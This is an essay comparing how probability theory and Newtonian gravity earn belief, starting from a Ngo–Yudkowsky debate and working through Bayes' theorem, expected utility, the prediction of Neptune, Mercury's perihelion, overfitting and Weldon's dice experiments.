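# Should probability theory be judged by its predictions, as Newtonian gravity is?

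## The question and the ideas it needs

Probability theory is the branch of mathematics that deals with uncertain events. Newtonian gravity is the physical theory that every body attracts every other. Scientists and engineers rely on both. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where calculations from Newton's theory had placed it, and successes like this are a large part of the usual case for believing a physical theory. No such discovery comes to mind for probability theory. This could be a gap in the case for it, or a sign that it doesn't need such a discovery, because observation may not be able to confirm mathematics.

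Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both write about artificial intelligence, argued over this question in 2021. Yudkowsky expects advanced AI to bring catastrophe by default, and part of his reasoning rests on expected utility theory, an account of how to choose under uncertainty. In the transcript of their discussion, Ngo asks which successful predictions that theory has made. A later log of a debate between Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, reprints Yudkowsky's fuller reply that probability theory and Newtonian gravity are different kinds of idea, and that people should hold them to different standards. Ngo answered that he wanted predictions mainly as a way to tell a well-defined concept from a suggestive metaphor.

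### Frameworks, theories and a die

An axiom is a statement that mathematicians accept without proof as a starting point. A theorem is a statement that they derive from axioms and definitions by logic alone. A formal framework, such as arithmetic or probability theory, consists of definitions, axioms and the theorems that follow from them. The axioms of probability theory are that no probability is negative, that the probabilities of all the possible outcomes add up to 1, and that if two outcomes cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their separate probabilities.

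A die is fair if all six faces have the same probability. The six probabilities add up to 1, so each must be 1/6. An assignment of probabilities to outcomes, like this one, is called a probability model. Two throws are independent if the probability of any pair of results is the product of their separate probabilities. So if the die is fair and the throws are independent, the probability of two sixes is 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, or just under 3%.

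Suppose somebody throws a real die twice, repeats this 3,600 times, and gets two sixes 300 times, when the expected number under the model is about 100. The derivation is still correct, since a fair die and independent throws do give two sixes a probability of 1/36. The premise has failed, so either the die is not fair or the throws affected one another. That premise is an application claim, meaning a claim that some part of the world satisfies a framework's assumptions closely enough for its theorems to hold there. A fair die could produce 300 double sixes by luck, so the result does not strictly contradict the premise. But chance typically moves such a count by only about 10 either way, and this one is 200 too high, so it is reasonable to reject the premise.

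Yudkowsky, in *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, credits the physicist E. T. Jaynes with stressing that the results of probability theory are theorems and follow inevitably. Their proofs don't use experimental results, so no experiment can invalidate them.

Newton's law of gravitation, by contrast, is an empirical theory, meaning a theory about how the actual world behaves that could be false even though it is consistent. Under this law, the attraction between two bodies grows with the product of their masses and weakens with the square of the distance between them. A world in which it weakened with the cube of the distance would contain no contradiction, so only observation can show which of these worlds we live in.

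In the log by Shah and Yudkowsky, Ngo places the theory of evolution about halfway between a new abstraction and a new empirical truth, which seems right. It is nearly a theorem that if organisms vary, pass their differences on, and leave more or fewer offspring because of them, the mix of traits in the population will tend to shift. But the common ancestry of all life on Earth is an empirical fact that could have been otherwise.

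### Advance prediction and retrodiction

An advance prediction is a consequence of a theory, stated before anyone knows whether it is true. The standard case is the prediction of Neptune from Newton's theory. A retrodiction is a consequence that matches a fact people already know. Kepler had described the planets' elliptical orbits decades before Newton derived them from his law of gravity, so the ellipses were a retrodiction of Newton's theory.

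Neither kind of consequence follows from a theory alone. To predict a planet's path, an astronomer needs the law of gravitation and a list of the other bodies that pull on the planet. Such a list is an auxiliary assumption, a premise we must add to a theory to derive anything observable. When a prediction fails, the added premise may be at fault.

Most people feel that an advance prediction counts for more than a retrodiction. The reason is not obvious, since a theory has the same consequences whether they are observed before or after it is proposed. The standard rule for weighing evidence helps identify it.

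### Bayes' theorem

Write P(H) for the probability of a hypothesis H before some piece of evidence E comes in, and P(H | E) for its probability given E. Bayes' theorem is the equation

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Bayes' theorem has a two-line proof. By the definition of conditional probability, the probability that H and E are both true equals both P(E | H) × P(H) and P(H | E) × P(E). Setting these products equal and dividing by P(E) gives P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

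Suppose a box holds ten dice. Nine are fair, and one is weighted to land on six half the time. Somebody draws a die at random, throws it twice and gets two sixes. How likely is this to be the weighted die?

| Hypothesis | Probability before the throws | Probability of two sixes on this hypothesis | Product | Probability after the throws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted die | 0.1 | 1/4 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
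| Fair die | 0.9 | 1/36 | 0.025 | 0.5 |

The two products add up to 0.05, which is P(E), the overall probability of two sixes. Dividing each product by 0.05 gives the last column. The two sixes have raised the probability that the die is weighted from one in ten to one in two, and a third six would raise it to three in four.

The formula does not include the date on which anybody learned E. If the numbers that go into it are right, two sixes support the weighted die equally well whether the player became suspicious before the throws or after them. But people who form a hypothesis afterwards tend to put in the wrong numbers. Suppose four throws come up 3, 5, 1, 6, and an onlooker then proposes that somebody rigged the die to produce exactly that sequence. The sequence had probability 1 on that hypothesis and 1/1,296 with a fair die, so it was 1,296 times as probable if the die was rigged in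 this way. There are also 1,296 possible sequences, and before the throws the onlooker had no more reason to suspect this one than any other, so the hypothesis should be given only 1/1,296 of the prior probability of rigging in general. The two factors cancel exactly, and the throws are no evidence of rigging. It is easy to forget the second factor after seeing the sequence. Having to name a sequence beforehand prevents this mistake, which is a good part of why advance predictions are valuable.

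The box also makes things easy by fixing the list of alternatives. Nobody supplies such a list for a scientific theory. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*, model the rivals of a theory as a finite set and consider how accurate a calculation is when it includes only some of them. Leaving out an improbable rival can make the result badly wrong. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that a prankster has swapped the drawn die for one with a six on every face. This hardly matters after two sixes, but after ten in a row the prank has a probability of about 91%. Someone who had left it off the list would instead be more than 99.9% sure that the die was the weighted one.

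The axioms of probability are mostly uncontroversial, but their interpretation is not, as the discussion site LessWrong notes in its entry on probability theory. For frequentists, a probability is an objective feature of a physical system that shows up as a frequency over many trials, so only repeatable events have one. For Bayesians, it is a degree of belief, which a person can also attach to a theory or to an event that has never happened. Both can accept the one in ten for the box, but only Bayesians can give a probability to Newton's law. In *The Credence Assumption*, Masrani attacks the idea that the laws of probability bind anyone who holds beliefs, but he explicitly does not object to using probability as an instrument. He is rejecting the application claim that degrees of belief are among the things the axioms describe, which he can do without disputing any theorem.

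### Expected utility

Expected utility theory extends probability to choice. A utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. According to the theory, an agent ranks options by their expected utility.

A farmer has to decide whether to cover a crop for the night, and the chance of frost is 0.2. An undamaged crop is worth 100 to the farmer. Covering it costs 10 and protects it fully, so the farmer is left with 90 in any weather. An uncovered crop that freezes is worth 20.

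- Cover the crop: 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 90 = 90.
- Leave it uncovered: 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84.

Covering the crop scores higher. If the chance of frost were 0.1, leaving it uncovered would score higher, 92 to 90, and the two options would tie at 0.125.

On four nights out of five, though, the farmer who covers the crop will have wasted the expense. The option with the higher expected utility is often the one that will probably turn out worse. The essay *On expected utility, part 2* defends choices of this kind, in its case long shots at a large gain, and acknowledges that a reasonable choice doesn't make a loss any less of a loss. We can therefore learn almost nothing from one mild night about whether the farmer chose well. We can learn something from a long run of nights, but mostly about whether the 0.2 is accurate. If frost comes on half the nights to which the forecaster gives a 20% chance,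 the forecaster's probability model is wrong, but that error doesn't count against the arithmetic that turned the model's probability into a recommendation.

The phrase "an agent ranks options" is ambiguous. The *Decision Theory FAQ* separates normative decision theory, which concerns what an ideally rational agent would choose, from descriptive decision theory, which concerns what actual agents choose. (It adds a prescriptive branch, on how actual agents could choose better.) Suppose the farmer leaves the crop uncovered. If expected utility theory is a standard of rational choice, the farmer has failed to meet it, and this is not evidence against the theory. If the theory describes how farmers behave, the same act is evidence against it. How strong that evidence is depends on an auxiliary assumption about the farmer's utilities, which nobody has observed. A farmer with good insurance might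 value the frozen crop at 70, in which case leaving it uncovered scores 94 and is what the theory implies. Forecasting what a future agent will do requires the descriptive reading and independent evidence of what that agent values.

### Three questions

Arguments about whether a theory has earned belief by its predictions tend to run three questions together.

*Is the framework sound?* A framework is sound if its definitions are clear, its axioms are consistent with one another and its proofs are valid. Mathematicians can check this without experiments such as throwing dice. Vagueness is as bad a defect as contradiction, because nobody can derive anything definite from a vague concept. Ngo's reply to Yudkowsky in the log, "Does the abstraction even make sense?", is a question about soundness.

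*Does it apply here?* A sound framework may fit one part of the world and not another. The 3,600 pairs of throws are evidence about whether "fair and independent" describes one die thrown by one person. They don't show whether it describes the next die, let alone a pack of cards or a stock market. Yudkowsky thinks Ngo should have been asking how we know that the thing in front of us is close to the abstraction.

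*Does the forecast follow?* Suppose a casino manager tests a die, finds it fair, and forecasts that about one in 36 pairs of throws that evening will be a double six. At nine o'clock a player swaps the die. The theorem behind the forecast is true, and so is the manager's claim about the tested die, but the forecast fails because it depended on the unstated premise that this die would stay in play. In the transcript by Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky gives the example of a company that understands how to scale an app to a million users but fails long before that because it can't hire enough programmers to build the app. He describes such cases as correct arguments about the wrong subject. Ngo argues instead that a forecaster who tacitly assumes nothing else will get in the way has made that assumption part of the argument, so the argument is incorrect if the assumption is false. Yudkowsky accepts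 the point and adds that forecasters should learn to state such premises.

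## How Newtonian gravity was tested

Isaac Newton published his theory of gravity in the *Principia* in 1687. It draws on the law of gravitation, three laws of motion, and calculus, the mathematics of rates of change. Every one of the theory's predictions depended on all three, though people who praise those predictions usually have the law of gravitation in mind.

### Calculus, motion and gravitation

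According to Newton's laws of motion, a body keeps moving in a straight line at constant speed unless a force acts on it. The force on a body equals its mass times its acceleration, and two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other.

Michael Friedman (2002), in *Kant, Kuhn, And The Rationality Of Science*, accepts that Newton developed the calculus, the laws of motion and the law of gravitation together, to describe motion on Earth and in the heavens with one theory. But he thinks the three function too differently for observation to test them all together, which is how W. V. Quine thought our beliefs in general are tested. Acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, so nobody could state the second law of motion in its general form without calculus. And without the laws of motion, nobody could compare the law of gravitation with astronomical observations.

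The Moon provides a simple test, although an astronomer observes only its position at various times. Its acceleration can be calculated from those positions, because a body that circles at radius r with period T accelerates towards the centre at 4π²r/T². The Moon's orbit has a radius of about 384,000 km and takes 27.3 days, which gives 0.0027 metres per second squared. By the laws of motion, a force must be producing this acceleration, since otherwise the Moon would move in a straight line. This result can then be compared with the law of gravitation, which says that the Earth's pull weakens with the square of the distance from its centre. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as we are, so the pull there should be 60² = 3,600 times weaker. Dividing the acceleration of a falling stone, 9.8 metres per second squared, by 3,600 also gives 0.0027.

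Newton made this comparison himself, with the figures of his day. Someone who believed that heavenly bodies naturally move in circles could have accepted all the same observations without seeing any sign of a force.

Friedman doesn't think such presuppositions are permanent, since Einstein later replaced Newton's laws of motion as well as his law of gravitation. But he argues that while they are in place, they play a different role from the law of gravitation. If a comet had come back in the wrong decade, astronomers would have questioned the law of gravitation or their knowledge of the solar system, but it is hard to imagine anybody questioning calculus.

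### The Moon's orbit and Halley's comet

Every body in the solar system pulls on every other, so no planet moves in an exact ellipse. Newton thought calculating all these pulls at once was beyond any human mind. His successors approximated the orbits by starting with the largest force and adding the smaller ones as corrections.

The Moon's orbit once seemed to contradict Newton's law. The point of the orbit farthest from the Earth moves forward by about three degrees a month. Newton attributed this to the Sun's pull, but his method yielded only about half of the observed motion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Newton’s Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*. The French mathematician Alexis Clairaut got the same half and proposed in 1747 that the law of gravitation needed an extra term. He withdrew the proposal two years later, after he carried the approximation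 further and found that the terms everyone had neglected supplied the missing half, without any change to the law or to the bodies included in the calculation.

Clairaut next tried to predict when a comet would return. Edmond Halley had noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 followed similar paths, and he concluded that they were one comet that would return around the end of 1758. But the intervals between its appearances differed by more than a year. Clairaut suspected that Jupiter and Saturn were the cause, and he spent months with Joseph Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute calculating how the two planets had disturbed the comet's orbit. In November 1758 he announced that the planets would make its current orbit 618 days longer than the previous one, and that it would pass closest to the Sun within a month of mid-April 1759.

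An amateur astronomer in Saxony sighted Halley's comet on Christmas Day 1758. It passed closest to the Sun on 13 March 1759, about a month before the date Clairaut had predicted.

Clairaut's error of one month is better measured against the comet's delay than against the full 76 years. Anyone who knew the dates of the earlier visits could have forecast a return in the late 1750s without any theory of gravity. If the comet had repeated its last interval, it would have arrived in August 1757. Newton's theory added the delay, which Clairaut got wrong by about 31 days in 587. That is an error of 5%, compared with about 0.1% of the full 76 years. It is still a strong result, because a theory without the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would have given no reason to expect a delay of that size.

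### Neptune

William Herschel discovered the planet Uranus in 1781. By the 1840s it had drifted more than an arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree, or about a thirtieth of the full Moon's width) from its calculated path, even though the calculation included the pulls of Jupiter and Saturn. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England each supposed that an unknown planet was also pulling on Uranus, and used the deviations to calculate that planet's position.

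Le Verrier sent his result to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. Galle received the letter on 23 September 1846 and found Neptune that night, less than one degree from the position Le Verrier had given.

The planets all stay close to one great circle in the sky. If Le Verrier had picked a random point on that circle, the chance of landing within a degree of an undiscovered planet would have been about 2 in 360, or 1 in 180. So the sighting was at least 100 times more probable if he was broadly right than if he had picked at random.

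He was only broadly right, though. To make the problem manageable, he started from an old rule of thumb about the spacing of the planets, which suggested a distance of about 38 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. His final orbit had an average distance of about 36 and a period of 217 years, whereas Neptune's actual distance is 30 and its period is 165 years. He also made the planet about twice as massive as it is. These errors partly offset one another, since a heavier planet farther away can exert a similar pull, and his false orbit kept the planet in nearly the right direction during the decades that mattered. The American mathematician Benjamin Peirce called the discovery a happy accident. That seems too harsh, because the deviations of Uranus constrained the planet's direction best, but this celebrated prediction did rest on a false auxiliary assumption.

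### Mercury and Vulcan

By modern figures, Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, advances around the Sun by about 574 arcseconds a century relative to the stars. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 531 of these, but Newton's theory does not explain the remaining 43. Le Verrier announced the discrepancy in 1859 and put it at 38 arcseconds, which the American astronomer Simon Newcomb revised to 43 in 1882.

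Le Verrier tried what had worked with Uranus. He proposed that a planet, or a group of small bodies, was circling between Mercury and the Sun. Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor, then told him that he had seen a small dark disc cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier visited him, believed him, and calculated that the planet circled the Sun in a little under 20 days. Even by Le Verrier's figures, the planet, which became known as Vulcan, was far too light to explain the whole discrepancy.

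Vulcan should have crossed the Sun's face repeatedly and been visible beside the Sun during total eclipses. Astronomers watched for crossings on the expected dates and saw nothing convincing. Two observers reported new objects near the Sun at the eclipse of 1878, but the positions they gave didn't agree. The Lick Observatory in California photographed the area during the eclipses of 1901, 1905 and 1908 and found no unknown body anywhere near the required size, which ended the search for most astronomers.

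Others tried changing the law instead. Newton had proved a formula that tells us how much change is needed. As Smith, in *Closing the Loop*, reports it, if the force varies as the distance raised to the power n and the orbit is nearly circular, the angle from one farthest point to the next is

360° / √(3 + n).

With n = −2, the inverse-square law, the angle is exactly 360° and the orbit does not rotate. With n = −2.00000016, the angle is about a tenth of an arcsecond larger, which adds up to 43 arcseconds over the 415 orbits Mercury completes in a century. The astronomer Asaph Hall proposed this exponent in 1894. But it would also have rotated the Moon's orbit by about an extra 140 arcseconds a century, and within about ten years Ernest Brown's more accurate theory of the Moon had ruled that out.

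### Putnam on auxiliary assumptions

In 1974, Hilary Putnam used Newton's law of gravitation to argue against the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists derive predictions from a theory and reject the theory if the predictions are false. Putnam objected that the law doesn't imply any predictions. It gives the gravitational force between two bodies but doesn't specify which bodies exist or whether other forces are acting, so any motion is compatible with it.

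To calculate the Earth's orbit from Newton's theory, we have to add simplifying assumptions. *Hume, Popper, Putnam (2005)*, a set of university course notes, lists the ones in Putnam's example: only the Sun and the Earth exist, they exist in a hard vacuum, and no forces act on them except gravity. We know that these are false as stated, but we believe that whatever they leave out is too small to matter, and we can be wrong about that.

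When a prediction failed, astronomers blamed the assumptions they had used with Newton's law. They explained Uranus's unexpected orbit by proposing another planet, and Putnam thought that if this had failed they would have tried something else, such as a thin medium that slows the planets down. They treated Mercury's orbit as a small anomaly of unknown cause. Putnam considered this good scientific practice, because the law had succeeded almost everywhere else and nobody had a serious alternative. He argued that Newton's law is as good an example of a scientific theory as there is, and that it isn't falsifiable in the way Popper required.

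If astronomers can add an invisible planet whenever Newton's law makes a wrong prediction, it is not obvious why its correct predictions should count in its favor. This appears to undermine the standard of judging a theory by its predictions.

### Smith on what the deviations revealed

According to Smith's history of research on gravity, Newton knew by 1680 of seven methods for calculating the planets' orbits, all accurate to about five arcminutes. Agreement at that level couldn't show that one method described the true motions and the other six merely fitted the data, so it is hard to argue that agreement with observation was what made Newton's case. Two centuries later, Einstein's theory turned out to have been compatible with the same observations too. Its absence from the earlier comparison is a very large-scale example of the danger Fitelson and Thomason described, of leaving a rival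 off the list.

On Smith's account, astronomers were mostly not testing the law when they compared calculation with observation. They took the law to be exact and asked what other forces were at work. The procedure goes like this:

1. Calculate how the bodies would move if the known forces were the only ones.
2. Subtract the calculated motion from the observed motion, and look for a systematic remainder.
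3. Look for a physical source that would produce this remainder.
4. Check that the source also has effects other than the one that led to it.
5. Add the source to the calculation, and look for the next, usually smaller, remainder.

Step 4 stops this from being circular. Neptune had to be visible as well as explain the deviations of Uranus, and astronomers did see it. Within weeks, William Lassell also found a moon of Neptune, and astronomers used its motion to measure the planet's mass without relying on Uranus. With that mass and Neptune's true orbit, the calculations still accounted for the deviations of Uranus. Le Verrier made the same kind of proposal with Vulcan, but it failed at step 4.

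The procedure worked on the Earth too. Newton calculated the shape that the Earth would have if it were a spinning fluid of uniform density. By his figures, it would bulge at the equator enough to make a degree of latitude about 1.3% longer near the poles. He pointed out that any departure from these values would indicate that the density inside the Earth isn't uniform. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens had a rival theory that implied a different shape, and French expeditions in the 1730s and 1740s measured degrees of latitude in distant places, which allowed the two theories to be compared. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, Newton's results on the Earth's shape were the first in the *Principia* to receive sustained critical attention. They also mattered more than the orbits in one respect, because they depend on every particle of matter attracting every other, whereas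 most of his astronomical results need only attraction towards whole planets and the Sun.

Smith reports that by the end of the nineteenth century, the calculated positions of the planets were typically within two or three arcseconds of the observed ones, about a hundred times better than Kepler's rules could achieve. He regards the sources of discrepancies found along the way as much better evidence for Newtonian gravity than the agreement itself. A curve fitted to data can also deviate from later data, but there is no reason its deviations should lead to the discovery of a planet.

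Astronomers still accepted the sources after Einstein's theory replaced Newton's. Neptune, Jupiter's pull on Saturn and the Earth's uneven density had very nearly the same effects under the new theory as under the old. Smith therefore counts these details as the most secure knowledge the research produced. He thinks Newton's law also has a claim to knowledge, as an approximation that holds over a limited domain and was accurate enough there to establish the details.

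I would put one limit on how far this answers Putnam, and Mercury supplies it.

Astronomers searched for a source for half a century, but their failure to find one never showed that the law was wrong, since an undiscovered source was always possible. Still, the procedure isolated the problem, because astronomers could notice the 43 arcseconds a century only after calculating and subtracting the 531 that the other planets cause.

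To make predictions like those of Newtonian gravity, another theory therefore needs a precise law, a list of what else might interfere, and some way to check the items on that list separately.

### Whether the prediction has to come first

Astronomers predicted both Neptune and the date of the comet in advance. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much it matters that a prediction comes before the observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines predictivism as the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory was built to accommodate it.

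As with the dice, Bayes' theorem does not directly support this view. The probability that Neptune would be where Galle saw it, given Newton's law and the deviations of Uranus, was the same in 1845 as in 1847. If Galle had stumbled on the planet first and Le Verrier had done his calculation afterwards without using its position, the match would have been just as unlikely to happen by chance. The only difference is that we would have had to take Le Verrier's word that he hadn't used it.

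Hitchcock and Sober (2004) argue in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* that the problem with accommodation is overfitting, which means fitting a theory to the accidental errors in the data as well as to the real pattern. Suppose a student hangs five weights in turn from a spring and measures how far each one stretches it, with errors of a millimetre or two. The student then fits a straight line, which has two adjustable numbers, and a curve with five, which can pass through all five points exactly.

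| Weight (kg) | Measured stretch (cm) | Straight line (cm) | Five-number curve (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| 6 | not yet measured | 12.0 | 17.1 |

Unlike the line, the curve fits the known data perfectly, but it does so by fitting every small measurement error as well as the pattern. Its forecast for the sixth weight is therefore absurd, which will be clear if the spring then stretches by 12.1 cm.

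Now suppose the student had measured all six weights before fitting the line. It would still come within about 2 mm of every point with only two adjustable numbers, and this would still be good evidence for it, although it would have predicted nothing in advance. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodating known data is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. A theorist can guard against overfitting by penalizing each adjustable number, or by setting some of the data aside and testing the theory on them later. An advance prediction is most useful when we can't see whether the theorist took such care, because success is then a sign that they did. We need that sign less if we can count the theory's adjustable numbers ourselves.

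Hall's exponent is an example of the same thing from astronomy. Hall adjusted one number to fit one fact, so the fit was guaranteed. The exponent failed when somebody applied it to the Moon.

### Old evidence and general relativity

In November 1915 Einstein calculated the motion of Mercury from general relativity, his new theory of gravity. For each orbit, the theory implies an extra advance of the perihelion, in radians, of

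6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)).

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Sun, c is the speed of light, and a is the planet's average distance from the Sun (strictly, half the longest diameter of its orbit). The quantity e measures how far the orbit is from a circle. For Mercury, the formula gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 arcseconds a century.

General relativity's explanation of Mercury's perihelion advance was a retrodiction, since astronomers had known about the advance for more than fifty years. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that such cases are a problem for Bayesians, because Bayes' theorem, taken literally as a rule for changing one's current beliefs, gives no weight to evidence that is already known. Suppose somebody gives general relativity a probability of 0.1, and thinks an advance of this size would have a probability of only 0.02 if the theory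 were false. If they learned about Mercury now, the overall probability of the evidence would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118, and the probability of the theory would rise to 0.1/0.118, or about 0.85. But everyone who followed the subject in 1915 already knew about Mercury. For them the evidence had a probability of 1, with or without the theory, so the theorem leaves the theory's probability at 0.1.

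Bayesians have two main replies. One is to ask how probable the evidence would have been for someone who didn't know it, which is the calculation that gave 0.85. But it is hard to say what such a person would believe, since an astronomer who had never heard of Mercury's anomaly might think differently about many other things. The other reply is that Einstein learned something new in 1915, namely that his theory implies the 43 arcseconds. Standard Bayesian theory assumes that people already know all the logical consequences of their beliefs, so it has to be modified to allow for such a discovery. Neither reply has won general agreement. Few people conclude from this that Mercury was no evidence for general relativity, and it seems more reasonable to conclude that the literal rule is incomplete.

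The worry about overfitting is more serious here than it may look, because Einstein knew the figure his theory had to match. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso had calculated Mercury's motion from an earlier version of the theory and got 18 arcseconds, and he gave that version up partly because the result was too small. So the known figure played some part in his choice of theory. But every quantity in the final formula had been measured for other purposes, and he could not adjust an exponent or add a planet to make the result fit, so a wrong theory could easily have given 18 arcseconds again, or 100.

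General relativity also predicted, before anyone had measured it, that starlight grazing the Sun would bend by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice what a simple Newtonian calculation gives. British expeditions tested this at the eclipse of 1919, and the success made Einstein famous. Their two main results were about 1.6 and 2.0 arcseconds, with considerable uncertainty. Mercury's advance, though known before the theory, was probably better evidence, because astronomers had measured it with a much smaller percentage error and had already spent decades ruling out other explanations.

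## What probability theory claims, and what gives way when its predictions fail

The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published the standard axioms of probability theory in 1933, in a book known as the *Grundbegriffe* ("basic concepts"). The axioms specify far less than Newton's law of gravity, which gives the force between any two bodies and so gave astronomers something definite to compare with their observations.

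### Kolmogorov's axioms

Let Ω be the set of all possible outcomes of some process. An event is a set of outcomes. For one throw of a die, Ω is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}, and the event "an even number" is {2, 4, 6}. If A and B are events, then so are "not A" and "A or B". A function P gives each event a number, its probability, and obeys the three axioms given earlier, which in symbols are:

- P(A) ≥ 0 for every event A.
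- P(Ω) = 1.
- P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A ∩ B = ∅. (A ∪ B is the event "A or B", and A ∩ B = ∅ means that A and B have no outcome in common.)

Kolmogorov added one more axiom, which matters only when there are infinitely many events. If each of the events A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on contains the next, and no outcome belongs to all of them, then P(Aₙ) tends to 0. In Shafer and Vovk's translation (2003, *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*), he says it is hardly possible to explain the axiom's empirical meaning, because any process we observe gives us only finitely many events. He limited himself "arbitrarily" to models that satisfy it because researchers had found this expedient, a reason few people would accept for a law of nature.

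The axioms give 1 to Ω and 0 to the empty set but leave the other initial probabilities open, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out. A die that shows six 90% of the time satisfies them as well as a fair one does. P doesn't even have to involve chance. Let P(A) be the fraction of France's land area that lies in region A. This fraction is never negative, is 1 for the whole country, and adds up for regions that don't overlap, so it obeys the axioms too. In 1922 the Russian statistician Evgeny Slutsky proposed that mathematicians drop the word "probability" from the pure calculus and call its numbers "valences", which would make probability one interpretation of the calculus among several.

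### Two theorems about long runs

Most predictions that people draw from probability theory concern large numbers of trials, and they rest on two theorems. The older one is the law of large numbers, whose first version appeared in a book by Jacob Bernoulli in 1713. Suppose that n trials are independent and that an event has the same probability p in each of them. Let m be the number of trials in which it happens. Then for any margin ε greater than 0,

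P(|m/n − p| ≥ ε) → 0 as n → ∞.

If we toss a fair coin often enough, the fraction of heads will very probably be as close to 1/2 as we like. For n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p, the standard deviation of this fraction, which measures how far it typically strays from p, is √(p(1 − p)/n). That is 0.05 for 100 tosses of a fair coin and 0.005 for 10,000.

The theorem fails without some condition like independence. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin once and copies the result into all 10,000 rows of a table. Each row has a 1/2 probability of being heads, but the fraction of heads in the table is either 0 or 1.

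The other theorem, the central limit theorem, describes the shape of the deviations. Suppose that X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ are independent quantities with the same distribution, and that this distribution has a mean μ and a finite standard deviation σ greater than 0. Then for every number z,

P((X₁ + … + Xₙ − nμ) / (σ√n) ≤ z) → Φ(z) as n → ∞,

where Φ(z) is the area to the left of z under the bell-shaped normal curve. For large n, the sum therefore lands within σ√n of its expected value about 68% of the time, and within twice that distance about 95% of the time. Mathematicians have proved versions in which the distributions differ, but these require, roughly, that no few terms dominate the sum. If σ is infinite, as it is in some models of insurance losses, the theorem doesn't apply.

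Both theorems have the form "if these conditions hold, then this follows". Neither includes a claim that any actual coin meets the conditions, so a coin that lands heads 70% of the time contradicts neither of them.

The American philosopher Ronald Giere thought that scientific theories in general divide in this way. On his account, a theoretical model is a definition, such as "A Newtonian system is one that obeys the laws of motion and the law of gravitation." It sets out how to use a phrase, so no observation can count for or against it. A theoretical hypothesis is the claim, true or false, that some real system fits the definition. "The solar system is a Newtonian system" is a hypothesis, and Mercury's 43 arcseconds counted against it. Giere's hypotheses are application claims, and probability theory has them too, such as the claim that a particular set of dice, thrown in a particular way,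 gives independent trials with a probability of 1/3 for a five or a six.

### Weldon's dice

The English biologist W. F. R. Weldon collected data that tested this claim. The data cover 26,306 throws of twelve dice and list how many dice showed a five or a six on each throw. Fair dice should show a five or a six in about a third of the 315,672 results, or 105,224. The actual number was 106,602, which is 1,378 more than expected.

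If the dice were fair and independent, the standard deviation of the count (also called its standard error) would be

√(315,672 × 1/3 × 2/3) ≈ 265.

The excess is 1,378/265, or about 5.2 standard errors. By the central limit theorem, the probability of a deviation at least this large in either direction is about one in five million.

The statistician Karl Pearson used the same data to introduce a test of the whole distribution. Pearson (1900), in *On the criterion that a given system of deviations from the probable*, sorted the throws by how many of the twelve dice had shown a five or a six. For each of the 13 possible numbers, from 0 to 12, he squared the difference between the observed and expected frequencies and divided it by the expected frequency. The sum of these 13 figures is now known as chi-squared. The middle rows of his table were:

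| Fives and sixes among the twelve dice | Throws observed | Expected if the chance is 1/3 | Expected if the chance is 0.3377 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,265 | 3,345 | 3,215 |
| 3 | 5,475 | 5,576 | 5,465 |
| 4 | 6,114 | 6,273 | 6,269 |
| 5 | 5,194 | 5,018 | 5,115 |
| 6 | 3,067 | 2,927 | 3,043 |
| 7 | 1,331 | 1,254 | 1,330 |
| 8 | 403 | 392 | 424 |

Assuming a 1/3 chance of success for each die, Pearson calculated a chi-squared of 43.9 and put the odds against so bad a fit at 62,499 to 1. About a fifth of the chi-squared came from a single row, because eleven of the dice had succeeded in four throws, and the theory predicted one such throw. A statistician today would pool such rare rows, which raises the probability of a fit this bad to about 3 in 10,000, still small enough to cast serious doubt on the premise.

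Weldon suggested replacing 1/3 with 0.3377, the observed proportion of fives and sixes. Pearson recalculated with that value and found that a fit as bad as this one would occur by chance about one time in eight. He concluded that the dice were biased.

Weldon had adjusted one number to match the total, as Hall did with Newton's exponent, so the total was bound to fit. But the new model could still have failed to match the 13 rows. If the dice had tended to land alike, for example, throws with very many successes and throws with very few would both have been more common than the model predicted. Instead, the whole distribution had shifted upwards, as it would if each die had a slightly higher chance of success than a fair die and the dice didn't affect one another. The data therefore gave a reason to abandon fairness and keep independence.

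There was also a physical explanation. Manufacturers hollowed the pips out of the faces, so the five and six lost more material than the two and one opposite them and came up slightly more often. People could check this without throwing the dice, by looking at the depth of the holes, and they could make better dice. Weldon's friend Francis Galton had accurate cubes cut from hard ebony. The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* advised readers repeating such trials to choose true cubes with shallow marks, and warned that cheap dice are usually inaccurate. Smith's procedure for gravity also works here, because the hollowed pips explain the failed prediction as Neptune did.

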